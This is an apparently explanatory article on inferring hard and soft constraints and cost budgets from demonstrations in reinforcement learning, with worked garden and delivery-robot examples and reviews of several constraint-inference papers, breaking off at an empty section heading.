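# Constraint inference with soft constraints, cost budgets and imperfect demonstrators

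## What is constraint inference, and what does it assume about the demonstrator?

Constraint inference is the task of working out, from recordings of someone's behaviour, which rules they were following. Researchers in machine learning and robotics study it because people obey many rules they could not write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers merging onto a highway, who need only a small gap to the next car in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but a larger one in fast traffic and bad weather. A programmer would struggle to write a formula for this rule, but could record careful drivers and try to infer it from their behaviour.

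The demonstrator is the person or program whose behavior is recorded. Most papers use the term "expert", which implies that the demonstrator does the task well.

Constraint inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the same kind of recordings to estimate what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Rules need a method of their own because a penalty large enough to explain the demonstrations may be too small to enforce the rule elsewhere. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a route-finding example. Suppose the shortest path earns 10 points and runs through a certain spot, the next best path earns 9 and avoids it, and the demonstrator always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 points on the spot explains this as well as a ban does. In a new place where the second path earns only 8, the short path still scores 8.5 after the penalty, so a robot that learned the penalty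 drives through the spot, while a robot that learned the ban goes round it.

### States, costs and budgets

The Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position on a grid. An action is something the robot can do there, such as moving one cell left, and leads to a next state, either with certainty or by chance. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores action $a$ in state $s$.

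A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost function $c(s,a)$, which counts towards breaking a rule, and a cost budget $\beta$, the amount of expected total cost that a policy may run up. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \beta .$$

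Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over the trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost stays within the budget.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses the budget $\beta$ to distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. If $\beta$ is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard, and a policy can never take a step that carries a cost. If $\beta$ is above zero, the constraint is soft, and a policy may take such steps as long as the average cost stays within the budget.

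Constraint inference is the problem of finding the cost function, given the states, the actions, the reward and a set of demonstrations.

### Rewards the demonstrator passed up

A cartoon in the paper by Anwar and colleagues shows where the evidence for a constraint comes from. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the reward favours getting there quickly. The lower bridge is shorter, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge, while the demonstrator takes the upper one. The demonstrator's choice is worse under the reward alone, so an observer who trusts the demonstrator concludes that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

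Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this into a strict argument. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, any trajectory that scores better and respects all the known restrictions must break an unknown one. Their algorithm randomly samples such trajectories, divides the space into cells, and marks each cell safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every sampled trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell. The second condition is weak because it doesn't identify which cells are unsafe.

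Constraint inference requires the observer to know the demonstrator's reward. Chou and colleagues point out that if the observer has to infer the reward as well as the constraint, a swerve could be an attempt to avoid a penalty or a better way of doing the task. The method also works only for binding constraints, which change what the demonstrator does. For example, the recordings can't reveal a ban on entering an area the demonstrator had no reason to enter.

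Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint learning tends to produce rules that forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. If a strict rule and a milder one differ only in places the demonstrator never visited, both fit the demonstrations equally well.

### The likelihood of a demonstration

Real demonstrators do not always pick the best trajectory. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore borrowed a probabilistic model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a demonstrator picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Such a demonstrator, a Boltzmann demonstrator, usually does well and sometimes does worse. To this Scobee and Sastry added a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs. For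 a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$,

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'} e^{R(\xi')}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi').$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ equals 1 if the trajectory contains nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise, and $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes how strongly the demonstrator favors high-reward trajectories. The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

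Suppose a robot has to cross a garden. It can go through a flower bed (reward 3), go round the bed (reward 2) or take a long detour (reward 0).

| Route | Reward | $e^{R}$ | Probability with no rule | Probability with the bed forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the bed | 3 | 20.09 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Round the bed | 2 | 7.39 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Long detour | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

With no rule, the three exponentials add up to 28.47, and each route's probability is its exponential divided by that sum. Forbidding the bed removes 20.09 and leaves 8.39 as the sum for the other two routes. A recording in which the robot stays off the bed is therefore 28.47/8.39, or about 3.4, times as probable under the rule as without it. Ten such recordings together are about 200,000 times as probable under the rule.

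If one of the ten recordings shows a crossing, that recording has probability zero under the rule. The likelihood of the whole set is the product of the ten probabilities, so it is zero too. A single crossing therefore rules out the ban under this model, however many clean recordings there are, and the model cannot treat the crossing as a slip or as an exception that the rule tolerates.

### Searching for the smallest set of prohibitions

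Since the rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on $C$, the likelihood is highest for the set $C$ that allows every demonstration and makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible. Among the sets that allow every demonstration, this is the one that forbids the trajectories with the greatest total probability under an unconstrained demonstrator.

Taken literally, that rule bans everything absent from the recordings. The usual remedy is to look for the minimal constraint, the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry build this set greedily from candidates that each forbid one state, one action or one feature (a property of a step, such as being on grass). Their algorithm computes the share of trajectories that would violate each candidate and adds the candidate with the largest share that no demonstration violates. It then recomputes the shares under the enlarged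 set and repeats. Finding the best combination is computationally intractable, but the greedy choice always removes at least 63% of the trajectory probability that the best combination of the same size would remove.

The search stops when adding another prohibition brings too little improvement. Scobee and Sastry measure improvement by the reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted trajectories match the recorded ones and grows with the mismatch. In their main experiments, a prohibition had to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1.

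In the garden example, the inferred constraints depend heavily on that threshold. Suppose all ten recordings go round the bed. Forbidding the bed reduces the divergence by 1.22, so the search adds the ban. The long detour then makes up 12% of the predicted trajectories but none of the recorded ones. Forbidding it reduces the divergence by a further 0.13, just enough to pass the threshold, so the search bans the detour too. However, a robot free to take the detour would still leave it out of all ten recordings more than a quarter of the time. The ban on the detour is a spurious constraint, a rule that the demonstrator was not following.

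Scobee and Sastry's own tests had the same problem. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the search found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because a robot heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. Lowering the threshold produced more false prohibitions, and adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely even though many of its rules were wrong, so a close match is weak evidence that the rules are correct.

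In a second test, they recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the reward from walks across the same floor when it was empty. The search found the obstacle in the middle but missed some of its cells, and it added three false prohibitions elsewhere. Lowering the threshold to capture the missing cells risked adding more false prohibitions.

### From grids to neural networks

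A list of candidate prohibitions works on a grid but not for a robot whose joints move continuously. Anwar and colleagues instead used a neural network $\zeta$ that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for a permitted step and close to 0 for a forbidden one. The product of these numbers along a trajectory replaces the indicator $\mathbb{1}_C$.

Training alternates between two jobs. The first is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current guess at the rule. The second is to correct the guess by comparing $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ with $M$ trajectories $\hat\tau_j$ sampled from that policy. The network's parameters $\theta$ move along

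$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j).$$

The first term raises the network's output on steps that the demonstrator took, and the second lowers it on steps that the policy took. Steps common to both cancel out, so the network learns to prohibit what the reward-seeking policy does and the demonstrator does not. In the garden, the first policy would mostly cross the bed, the correction would lower the network's output there, and the next policy would go round it. A further term in the objective rewards outputs near 1, which keeps the set of prohibitions small. Methods built on this loop are called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

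Anwar and colleagues set out to recover hard constraints, but they still set the budget to a very small positive value. The network never outputs exactly 1, so every policy appears to incur some cost, and a budget of zero would leave no policy to choose.

They tested ICRL on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, both of which find it easier to move backwards than forwards, and forbade them to cross a line behind the starting point. Agents trained with ICRL performed as well as the demonstrator, as did agents trained with a rival method adapted from imitation learning. The results differed when the rules learned from Ant were imposed on a different robot and on an Ant with two disabled legs. Only ICRL's rules let the new robots match the demonstrator. The rival's rules led to zero violations but less reward than training with no rule at all, because they banned far too much. A low violation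 rate (the share of trajectories that break the true rule) can therefore come from an overly strict rule as easily as from the right one. For this reason, the benchmark in Liu, Luo and colleagues' *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports the reward an agent collects before its first violation.

Multiplying scores along the trajectory can also be too strict. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that a single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look forbidden, so an agent in doubt has no incentive to recover. Small doubts also add up, since a hundred steps that each score 0.99 give a product of only 0.37.

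### Four assumptions about the demonstrator

The methods so far assume that the researcher knows the reward, that the demonstrator acts almost optimally and never breaks the rule, and that all recordings come from one kind of demonstrator. Recent work still relies on some of these assumptions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do not need a known model of how the robot moves, but their main setting assumes a known reward and optimal demonstrations without violations. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the known reward and the single kind of demonstrator, but they still assume full compliance, because they consider banning only states that no demonstrator visited. Researchers create some of this compliance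 by filtering the data. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the standard procedure runs trained agents and keeps only the trajectories that respect the rule.

The garden gives an idea of what each assumption is worth.

1. If the researcher has the reward wrong, a preference can pass for a rule. Suppose soft soil makes crossing the bed worth −1 to the robot and the researcher still believes it is worth 3; ten recordings will then contain no crossing about two times in three, and the search will ban a bed that was open all along.
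2. If the demonstrator is far from optimal, ignorance can pass for a rule. Ten recordings of a novice who knows only the long detour would lead the search to forbid both the bed and the path round it.
3. If the demonstrator sometimes breaks the rule, the rule can vanish. After one recorded crossing the search can no longer ban the bed, and a robot that relies on the result will cross it 71% of the time.
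4. If the recordings mix demonstrators, one person's licence can cancel another's ban. Where gardeners may walk on the bed and visitors may not, a single gardener in the data is enough to erase the visitors' rule.

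## What makes a constraint soft, and what is a cost budget?

One recorded crossing of the flower bed was enough to rule out a hard ban, but it is consistent with a soft constraint. Papers use "soft" in several senses, and a demonstrator who obeys a soft constraint in one sense can appear to violate it in another.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) explains the most common meaning of a soft constraint with a limit on energy. The rule "do not use more than 3 units" is a hard constraint if it applies to every trip and a soft constraint if it applies to the average across trips. Three trips that use 2, 2 and 5 units break the hard constraint but satisfy the soft one, because their average is 3.

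### One limit, written four ways

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and uses 5 units of energy, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and uses 2. Let $R(\tau)$ be the total undiscounted reward of a trip $\tau$, and let $C(\tau)$ be its total undiscounted cost, which here is the energy used. The table gives the robot's best policy under four kinds of rule.

| Rule | Formula | Best policy | Average energy | Trips above 3 units |
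|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)] \le 3$ | Fast route on 1 trip in 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Bound on every trajectory | $C(\tau) \le 3$ for every $\tau$ that $\pi$ can produce | Always slow | 2 | 0% |
| Chance constraint | $P_\pi(C(\tau) > 3) \le 0.1$ | Fast route on 1 trip in 10 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Penalty of $w = 1$ point per unit | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) - w\,C(\tau)]$ | Always fast | 5 | 100% |

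The penalty sets no limit. At 1 point per unit, the fast route is still worth more (5 points against 4), and at 2 points per unit, the robot would always go slowly. Gaurav and colleagues note that an earlier method by Glazier and colleagues, which learns "probabilistic" constraints, also uses a penalty, adding the learned constraint value to the reward as a negative number.

A chance constraint is a cost budget with a different cost. If a trip costs 1 when it uses more than 3 units and 0 otherwise, its average cost is the probability of going over, and the budget is 0.1. With a budget of zero, the same cost gives the bound on every trajectory. Because this cost depends on the whole trip, the right action depends on how many units the robot has already used. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example in which an agent with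 a budget of 0.5 chooses between an action that costs nothing and one that costs 0.5. Whether it can take the second and stay within budget depends on the cost it has already incurred. An observer who records only the agent's position would see it behave inconsistently in the same place.

Some chance constraints apply to single steps. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes one from McPherson and colleagues, which permits an action if the probability of landing in an unsafe state $\bar{s}$ is at most a threshold $\psi(\bar{s})$. These risks accumulate, so a robot that takes a 5% risk at each of 20 steps has a 64% chance of landing in an unsafe state at least once.

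Discounting also makes a constraint more tolerant of late violations. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the budget is above zero, an agent can visit any forbidden state, however high its cost, if it gets there late enough. In one of their tests, the discount factor is 0.7, the budget is 0.015 and a forbidden cell has a cost of 1. A visit at step 12 adds $0.7^{12} \approx 0.014$, which is within the budget.

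### Scores between 0 and 1

The benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues uses "soft constraint" for something else again. Its method learns a feasibility score $\phi(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that an action is safe, and sets the cost to

$$\hat{c}(s,a) = 1 - \phi(s,a).$$

The method learns a distribution over possible scores for each step to represent uncertainty in the score. A score of 0.5 therefore reflects the observer's doubt about the rule, not the demonstrator's leeway. In the benchmark, the true rules are simple bans, and a score of 0.5 may only mean that there were few recordings near that spot.

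The score $\phi$ determines a tolerance only once someone chooses a cost formula and a budget. The survey lists both $1-\phi$ and $-\log\phi$ as costs. A step that is almost certainly forbidden, with a score of 0.01, costs 0.99 under the first formula and 4.6 under the second. With a budget of 5, a trajectory could contain five such steps under the first formula but only one under the second.

### Why a compliant demonstrator breaks the rule on some trips

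Under the average limit of 3 units, a robot that always goes slowly leaves 1 unit unused, and one that always goes fast exceeds the limit by 2. Only a mix of the two uses the whole budget, and using it all earns the most reward (7.33 points per trip, against 6 for always going slowly). In larger problems too, the budget usually falls between the average costs of two deterministic policies, meaning policies that never randomise. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) searches over randomised policies because an optimal deterministic one may not exist.

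A policy can be optimal with very little randomness. A theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one budget, this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state, such as the fork where the robot's routes divide. González Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, prove a similar result for long-run averages, where a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough for one budget.

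So a demonstrator who obeys this budget perfectly uses 5 units on a third of its trips. It does not need to choose at random, since taking the fast route on every third trip gives the same average. An observer who thinks the limit applies to each trip would record a violation rate of 33%. If the observer then threw out the violating trips, as benchmark builders often do, only slow trips would be left, and a constraint search could return a ban on the fast route, which is stricter than the actual budget.

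However, a demonstrator has no reason to randomise if the budget is not binding or if some deterministic policy uses it up exactly. For instance, with a budget of 2 units the robot has to go slowly every time, because no trip uses less than 2 and a single fast trip would push the average over. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard in their survey when the budget equals the lowest cost of any trajectory, even if that cost is not zero.

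The need to randomise also disappears if the limit must hold at every later point, not just on average from the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves this by arguing, roughly, that if a policy randomises between two actions, each must then satisfy the limit by itself, so the agent can always take the one with the higher reward.

People may not want to randomise even when it would increase the reward. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that medical decision-making often favours a deterministic policy even if it is slightly worse. In one of its test problems, giving up randomisation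 reduced the reward by less than 1% for at least 80% of the starting points, though other policies lost much more. A delivery robot with a deterministic policy would always take the slow route, and its recordings would be identical to those of a robot with a limit on every trip.

### Turning a budget into a penalty

The standard way to solve a problem with a budget is to put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of cost above it. This gives the Lagrangian

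$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)] - \beta\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\beta$ is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) - \lambda C(\tau)]$, which is a penalty with $w = \lambda$. Yue and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Paternain and colleagues. It shows that if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly under the budget, then for some value $\lambda^*$ the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the budgeted one.

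For the delivery robot, $\lambda^* = (10-6)/(5-2) = 4/3$. At that penalty, both routes are worth 3.33 points. At 1.3 the robot always takes the fast route, and at 1.4 it always takes the slow one. A penalty of exactly 4/3 makes the one-in-three mixture optimal, but it makes every other mixture optimal too, so the robot still needs the budget to choose among them. With that qualification, a budget and a penalty produce the same behaviour in one fixed task.

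The penalty and the budget stop being equivalent when the task changes, because $\lambda^*$ depends on the rewards and on how much energy each route uses. In the next table, the penalty stays at 4/3 and the budget stays at 3.

| Change | With the budget | With the old penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route now earns 12 | Fast on 1 trip in 3, average 3 units | Always fast, average 5 units |
| Fast route now earns 9 | Fast on 1 trip in 3, average 3 units | Always slow, average 2 units |
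| Headwind adds 1 unit to both routes | Always slow, average 3 units | Routes still tied; the old mixture averages 4 units |

The old penalty is too lax in the first case and too strict in the second. In the third, the headwind doesn't change the choice between the two routes under the old penalty, because it adds the same amount to both.

### Should the constraint be folded into the reward?

An observer could learn a single correction to the known reward that combines the cost and its weight. Yue and colleagues call this inverse reward correction and compare it with ICRL, which learns the cost function separately. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for ICRL by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 for a discount factor of 0.7 and 10,000 for 0.99. These are bounds on how many samples are enough, so they don't prove that ICRL always needs more, but the correction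 did train faster in their experiments.

A correction that is large enough in one environment can be too small in another, like the penalty in the survey's route-finding example. In Yue and colleagues' example, a correction of −3 on a forbidden cell keeps an agent out when the goal is worth 10, but not when the goal is worth 20 and movement on the detour has become unreliable. They prove that for a correction to fail in this way, the change in rewards or dynamics must raise the value of a forbidden action, relative to the permitted ones, by more than the margin the correction had left. A cost function with a budget of zero avoids the problem as long as the action is forbidden in both environments, because any positive cost is a ban, whatever the reward.

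They tested this on four 7-by-7 grids. In the new environments, random moves were twice as common and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 times as much. Agents that used the old correction entered forbidden cells. Agents that used the learned cost function avoided them and earned as much reward as the demonstrator. A test on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, with three training runs, gave a similar result.

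For soft constraints the advantage is smaller. On one grid with a budget of 0.015, the correction stayed safe as the goal's reward rose from 1 to 1.4 but failed from 1.6 upwards, while the learned cost function was safe up to 2, the highest value they tried. But a learned cost function can fail when the dynamics change. In another of their examples, leaving out the discount, a cell on the shortest path has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the demonstrator goes around it. Any learned cost above 0.8, such as 0.85, explains the detour. If the step into the cell then succeeds only 90% of the time, the path's expected cost under the learned function falls to 0.765, so the inferred constraint allows the path even though its true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the budget.

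The demonstrator in this example is also not optimal if it may randomise, because it could take the shortest path 80% of the time, use the whole budget and earn more reward. For soft constraints, the theory that Yue and colleagues build on assumes that the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, but an optimal policy is rarely deterministic when the budget is binding.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the other side. Writing $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy, they start from the problem that ICRL solves:

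$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ and the cost function $c$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members, searching over $\lambda$ adds nothing, and the problem reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The formula also has no explicit budget. Rearranging it shows that the policy is penalized by $\lambda$ for each unit by which its average cost exceeds the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator's average cost serves as the budget.

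Their experiments used the five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with five training runs for each. Plain inverse reinforcement learning had a significantly lower violation rate than the benchmark's version of the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* on three of four summary statistics, and it earned about as much reward or more before the first violation. With three technical improvements, it earned significantly more of this reward on all four statistics. The most useful improvement was discouraging high costs on steps the demonstrator took. On HalfCheetah recordings in which 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories broke the rule, both methods had violation rates near zero, and the improved version earned significantly more reward only at 20%.

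The comparison is not exactly equivalent because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues ran the older method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. The benchmark's rules limit the robot's position, so the experiments provide little evidence about budgets above zero.

These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, who changed the environment and kept the old penalty. Hugessen and colleagues trained and tested in the same environment, where the right penalty can have the same effect as a budget. They argue that nothing is lost in transfer, because the learned term can serve as a cost function in the new task with a newly computed penalty weight. That is plausible, but they did not test it. For a soft constraint, it also requires a budget in the units of the learned term.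 If the delivery robot's learned term is 4/3 points per unit of energy, its energy budget of 3 becomes a budget of 4 points, since multiplying the cost and the budget by the same number leaves the rule unchanged. The observer could find the 4 by averaging the learned term over the recorded trips, but only because this budget is binding.

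## How can a soft constraint be learned from demonstrations?

The delivery robot with an average limit of 3 units uses both routes, so a search for steps it never takes would find nothing to forbid. The evidence for a soft constraint is how often the robot takes each route. It takes the fast route on only one trip in three, although it would do so every time if it were maximizing reward alone.

### Making better-paid policies too expensive

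Gaurav and colleagues use this evidence to search for a cost function. They take the reward as known and fix the budget $\beta$ in advance. As before, $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Their procedure keeps a set $\Pi$ of policies, empty at the start, and alternates between two steps. The policy step solves the task under the current cost function and adds the result to $\Pi$:

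$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi,c)\le\beta .$$

The adjustment step then looks for a cost function that makes even the cheapest policy in $\Pi$ as expensive as possible, while the demonstrator stays within the budget:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\beta .$$

A policy whose cost rises above $\beta$ is no longer available to the next policy step.

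In the delivery example, suppose both routes start with a cost of zero. The policy step returns a policy that always goes fast. The adjustment step then raises the cost of the fast route as far as it can. The demonstrator goes fast on one trip in three, so if the slow route's cost stays at zero, the fast route's cost can reach 9, which gives the demonstrator an average cost of 9/3 = 3 per trip. With these costs, the best policy also goes fast on one trip in three, so the search ends.

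The learned cost function produces the right behaviour, but it is wrong, because the routes really use 5 and 2 units. The error matters when the options change. Suppose roadworks close the slow route, and each day the robot can either take the fast route or stay in the depot, which uses no energy. The true limit lets it go out on 60% of days, but the learned costs allow only 33%. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the true constraint, since many cost functions can explain the same recordings.

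The demonstrator's learned cost in this example is exactly 3, the whole budget. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general version of this result for demonstrators who never randomise. If some action would earn more than the demonstrator's, any cost function that explains the demonstrator must make the demonstrator's expected total cost equal to the budget. Otherwise the demonstrator could have taken the better action with a small probability and stayed within the budget.

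### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. They assume that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator's.

The proof relies on one cost function that is always available:

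$$\hat{c}(s,a)=\frac{\beta\, r(s,a)}{J(\pi_E,r)} .$$

Under this function, policies that earn more reward have higher expected cost. The demonstrator's expected cost is exactly $\beta$, so any policy that earns more than the demonstrator's exceeds the budget. Every other policy in $\Pi$ earns more, because the demonstrator's policy is always within the budget, so the policy step never returns one with lower reward, and the uniqueness assumption rules out ties. The adjustment step can therefore push all of these policies over the budget, which forces the next policy step to find a new one. Since there are finitely many policies, the search must eventually reach the demonstrator's.

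The argument needs a budget above zero, because at $\beta=0$ the function $\hat{c}$ is zero everywhere. It also guarantees only that $\hat{c}$ reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, not that it recovers the true constraint. The function $\hat{c}$ is equivalent to the rule "do not earn more than the demonstrator", which fits any demonstrator who earns something. If a new route opened that earned 9 points and used 2 units, a robot with this cost function could average at most 7.33 points, while the true limit would allow 9.33.

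Uniqueness is a strong assumption when policies can randomise. If the robot may stay in the depot for 0 points, it can go fast on 73% of days and stay in on the others. It then earns the same 7.33 points as the demonstrator but uses 3.67 units on average. With such ties, the proof no longer rules out ending at the wrong policy. Gaurav and colleagues defend assuming finitely many policies because computers store parameters with limited precision. Limited precision would also make exact ties less likely, but it would leave many near-ties.

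### The algorithm they ran

The minimum over all collected policies is hard to optimise, so the practical version replaces it with the average cost of a weighted mixture of the policies in $\Pi$. The guarantee no longer holds after this change. Suppose the budget is 3 and $\Pi$ holds two policies that cost 2 and 10. The mixture's cost can keep rising because the second policy's cost rises, while the first stays within the budget and the policy step returns it again. Gaurav and colleagues argue that a policy left below the budget will usually resemble the demonstrator, and they report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

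To enforce the budget, they use a penalty method built on the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$. The adjustment step minimises

$$L(c) = -J(\pi_{\text{mix}},c)+\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(J(\pi_E,c)-\beta\big).$$

The second term is zero while the demonstrator is within the budget and grows once it goes over. Its weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough. In the delivery example, raising the cost of the fast route by 1 adds 1 to the cost of an always-fast policy and 1/3 to the demonstrator's. If $\lambda$ is below 3, the gain from the increase always exceeds the penalty, and the cost grows without limit. Gaurav and colleagues found the same kind of failure when they tried weights of 1.5, 15 and 150. The smallest was too weak, and they settled on 15. They also tried the more usual Lagrangian method, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training, but $\lambda$ oscillated, and the share of demonstrations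 that satisfied the learned constraint rose and then fell.

In the policy step, whenever the policy is over the budget, the algorithm changes it to reduce its cost, and then improves its reward without taking the cost into account. This keeps the policy only approximately within the budget.

Training also becomes harder when the learned policy starts to resemble the demonstrator, because the loss then pushes the cost of the same steps both up and down. Gaurav and colleagues reduce this conflict with a density model, a neural network trained to estimate how common each state-action pair is in the demonstrations. A step counts as unlike the demonstrator's if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above the demonstrator's average. Each trajectory's weight in the loss is the share of its steps that are unlike the demonstrator's, and policies with more of these steps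 get more weight in the mixture. The reweighting helped a little in their tests. The mixture may matter more, since a version without the mixture or the reweighting diverged or cycled on one of the grids.

With a soft constraint, the reweighting carries a risk that the experiments did not test. If the robot's budget were 4 units, the demonstrator would take the fast route on two trips in three. If each route is treated as a single step, the density model would then class the fast route as normal, and trajectories along it would get no weight, even though the budget limits that route.

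### Tests with a known rule

Gaurav and colleagues compared their method with two others. The ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues looks for hard constraints. The imitation baseline trains a network to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's and uses the network's output as the constraint. Each dataset had 50 trajectories, and each result is an average over five training runs.

The tasks were two 7-by-7 grids, two versions of CartPole and the two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. One version requires the cart to stay to the right of a line, and the other forbids pushing it further outwards once it is far from the centre.

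They measured constraint error and dissimilarity, and lower is better for both. Constraint error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs over an even grid of states and actions. Dissimilarity measures how much of the learned policy's visiting pattern would have to move, and how far, to match the demonstrator's.

| Task | Budget $\beta$ | Error: Gaurav and colleagues | Error: ICRL | Error: imitation | Dissimilarity: Gaurav and colleagues | Dissimilarity: ICRL | Dissimilarity: imitation |
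|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| Grid B | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 1.29 |
| CartPole, stay right | 50 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.63 | 12.32 | 1.80 |
| CartPole, stay near the middle | 30 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 13.21 | 7.23 |
| Ant | 5 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 6.84 | 9.50 | 8.02 |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 10.16 | 7.50 | 14.38 |

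Their method had the lowest constraint error on every task. On the grids, where the true cost of a cell is 0 or 1, an error of 0.04 is equivalent to getting two of the 49 cells completely wrong, and 0.25 to getting about 12 wrong. The dissimilarity results are less clear. On Grid B and the first CartPole task, the imitation baseline did about as well as their method. On HalfCheetah, ICRL's policy matched the demonstrator best, even though its constraint error was seven times that of their method.

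The comparison with ICRL may also make the new method look better than it is. Gaurav and colleagues ran ICRL with a budget of zero, while the demonstrators had budgets of up to 50. In CartPole, the cart may start inside the forbidden region, and a hard constraint cannot explain demonstrations that start by violating it. Gaurav and colleagues also suggest that ICRL might have needed more careful tuning for each task.

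### How soft were the constraints?

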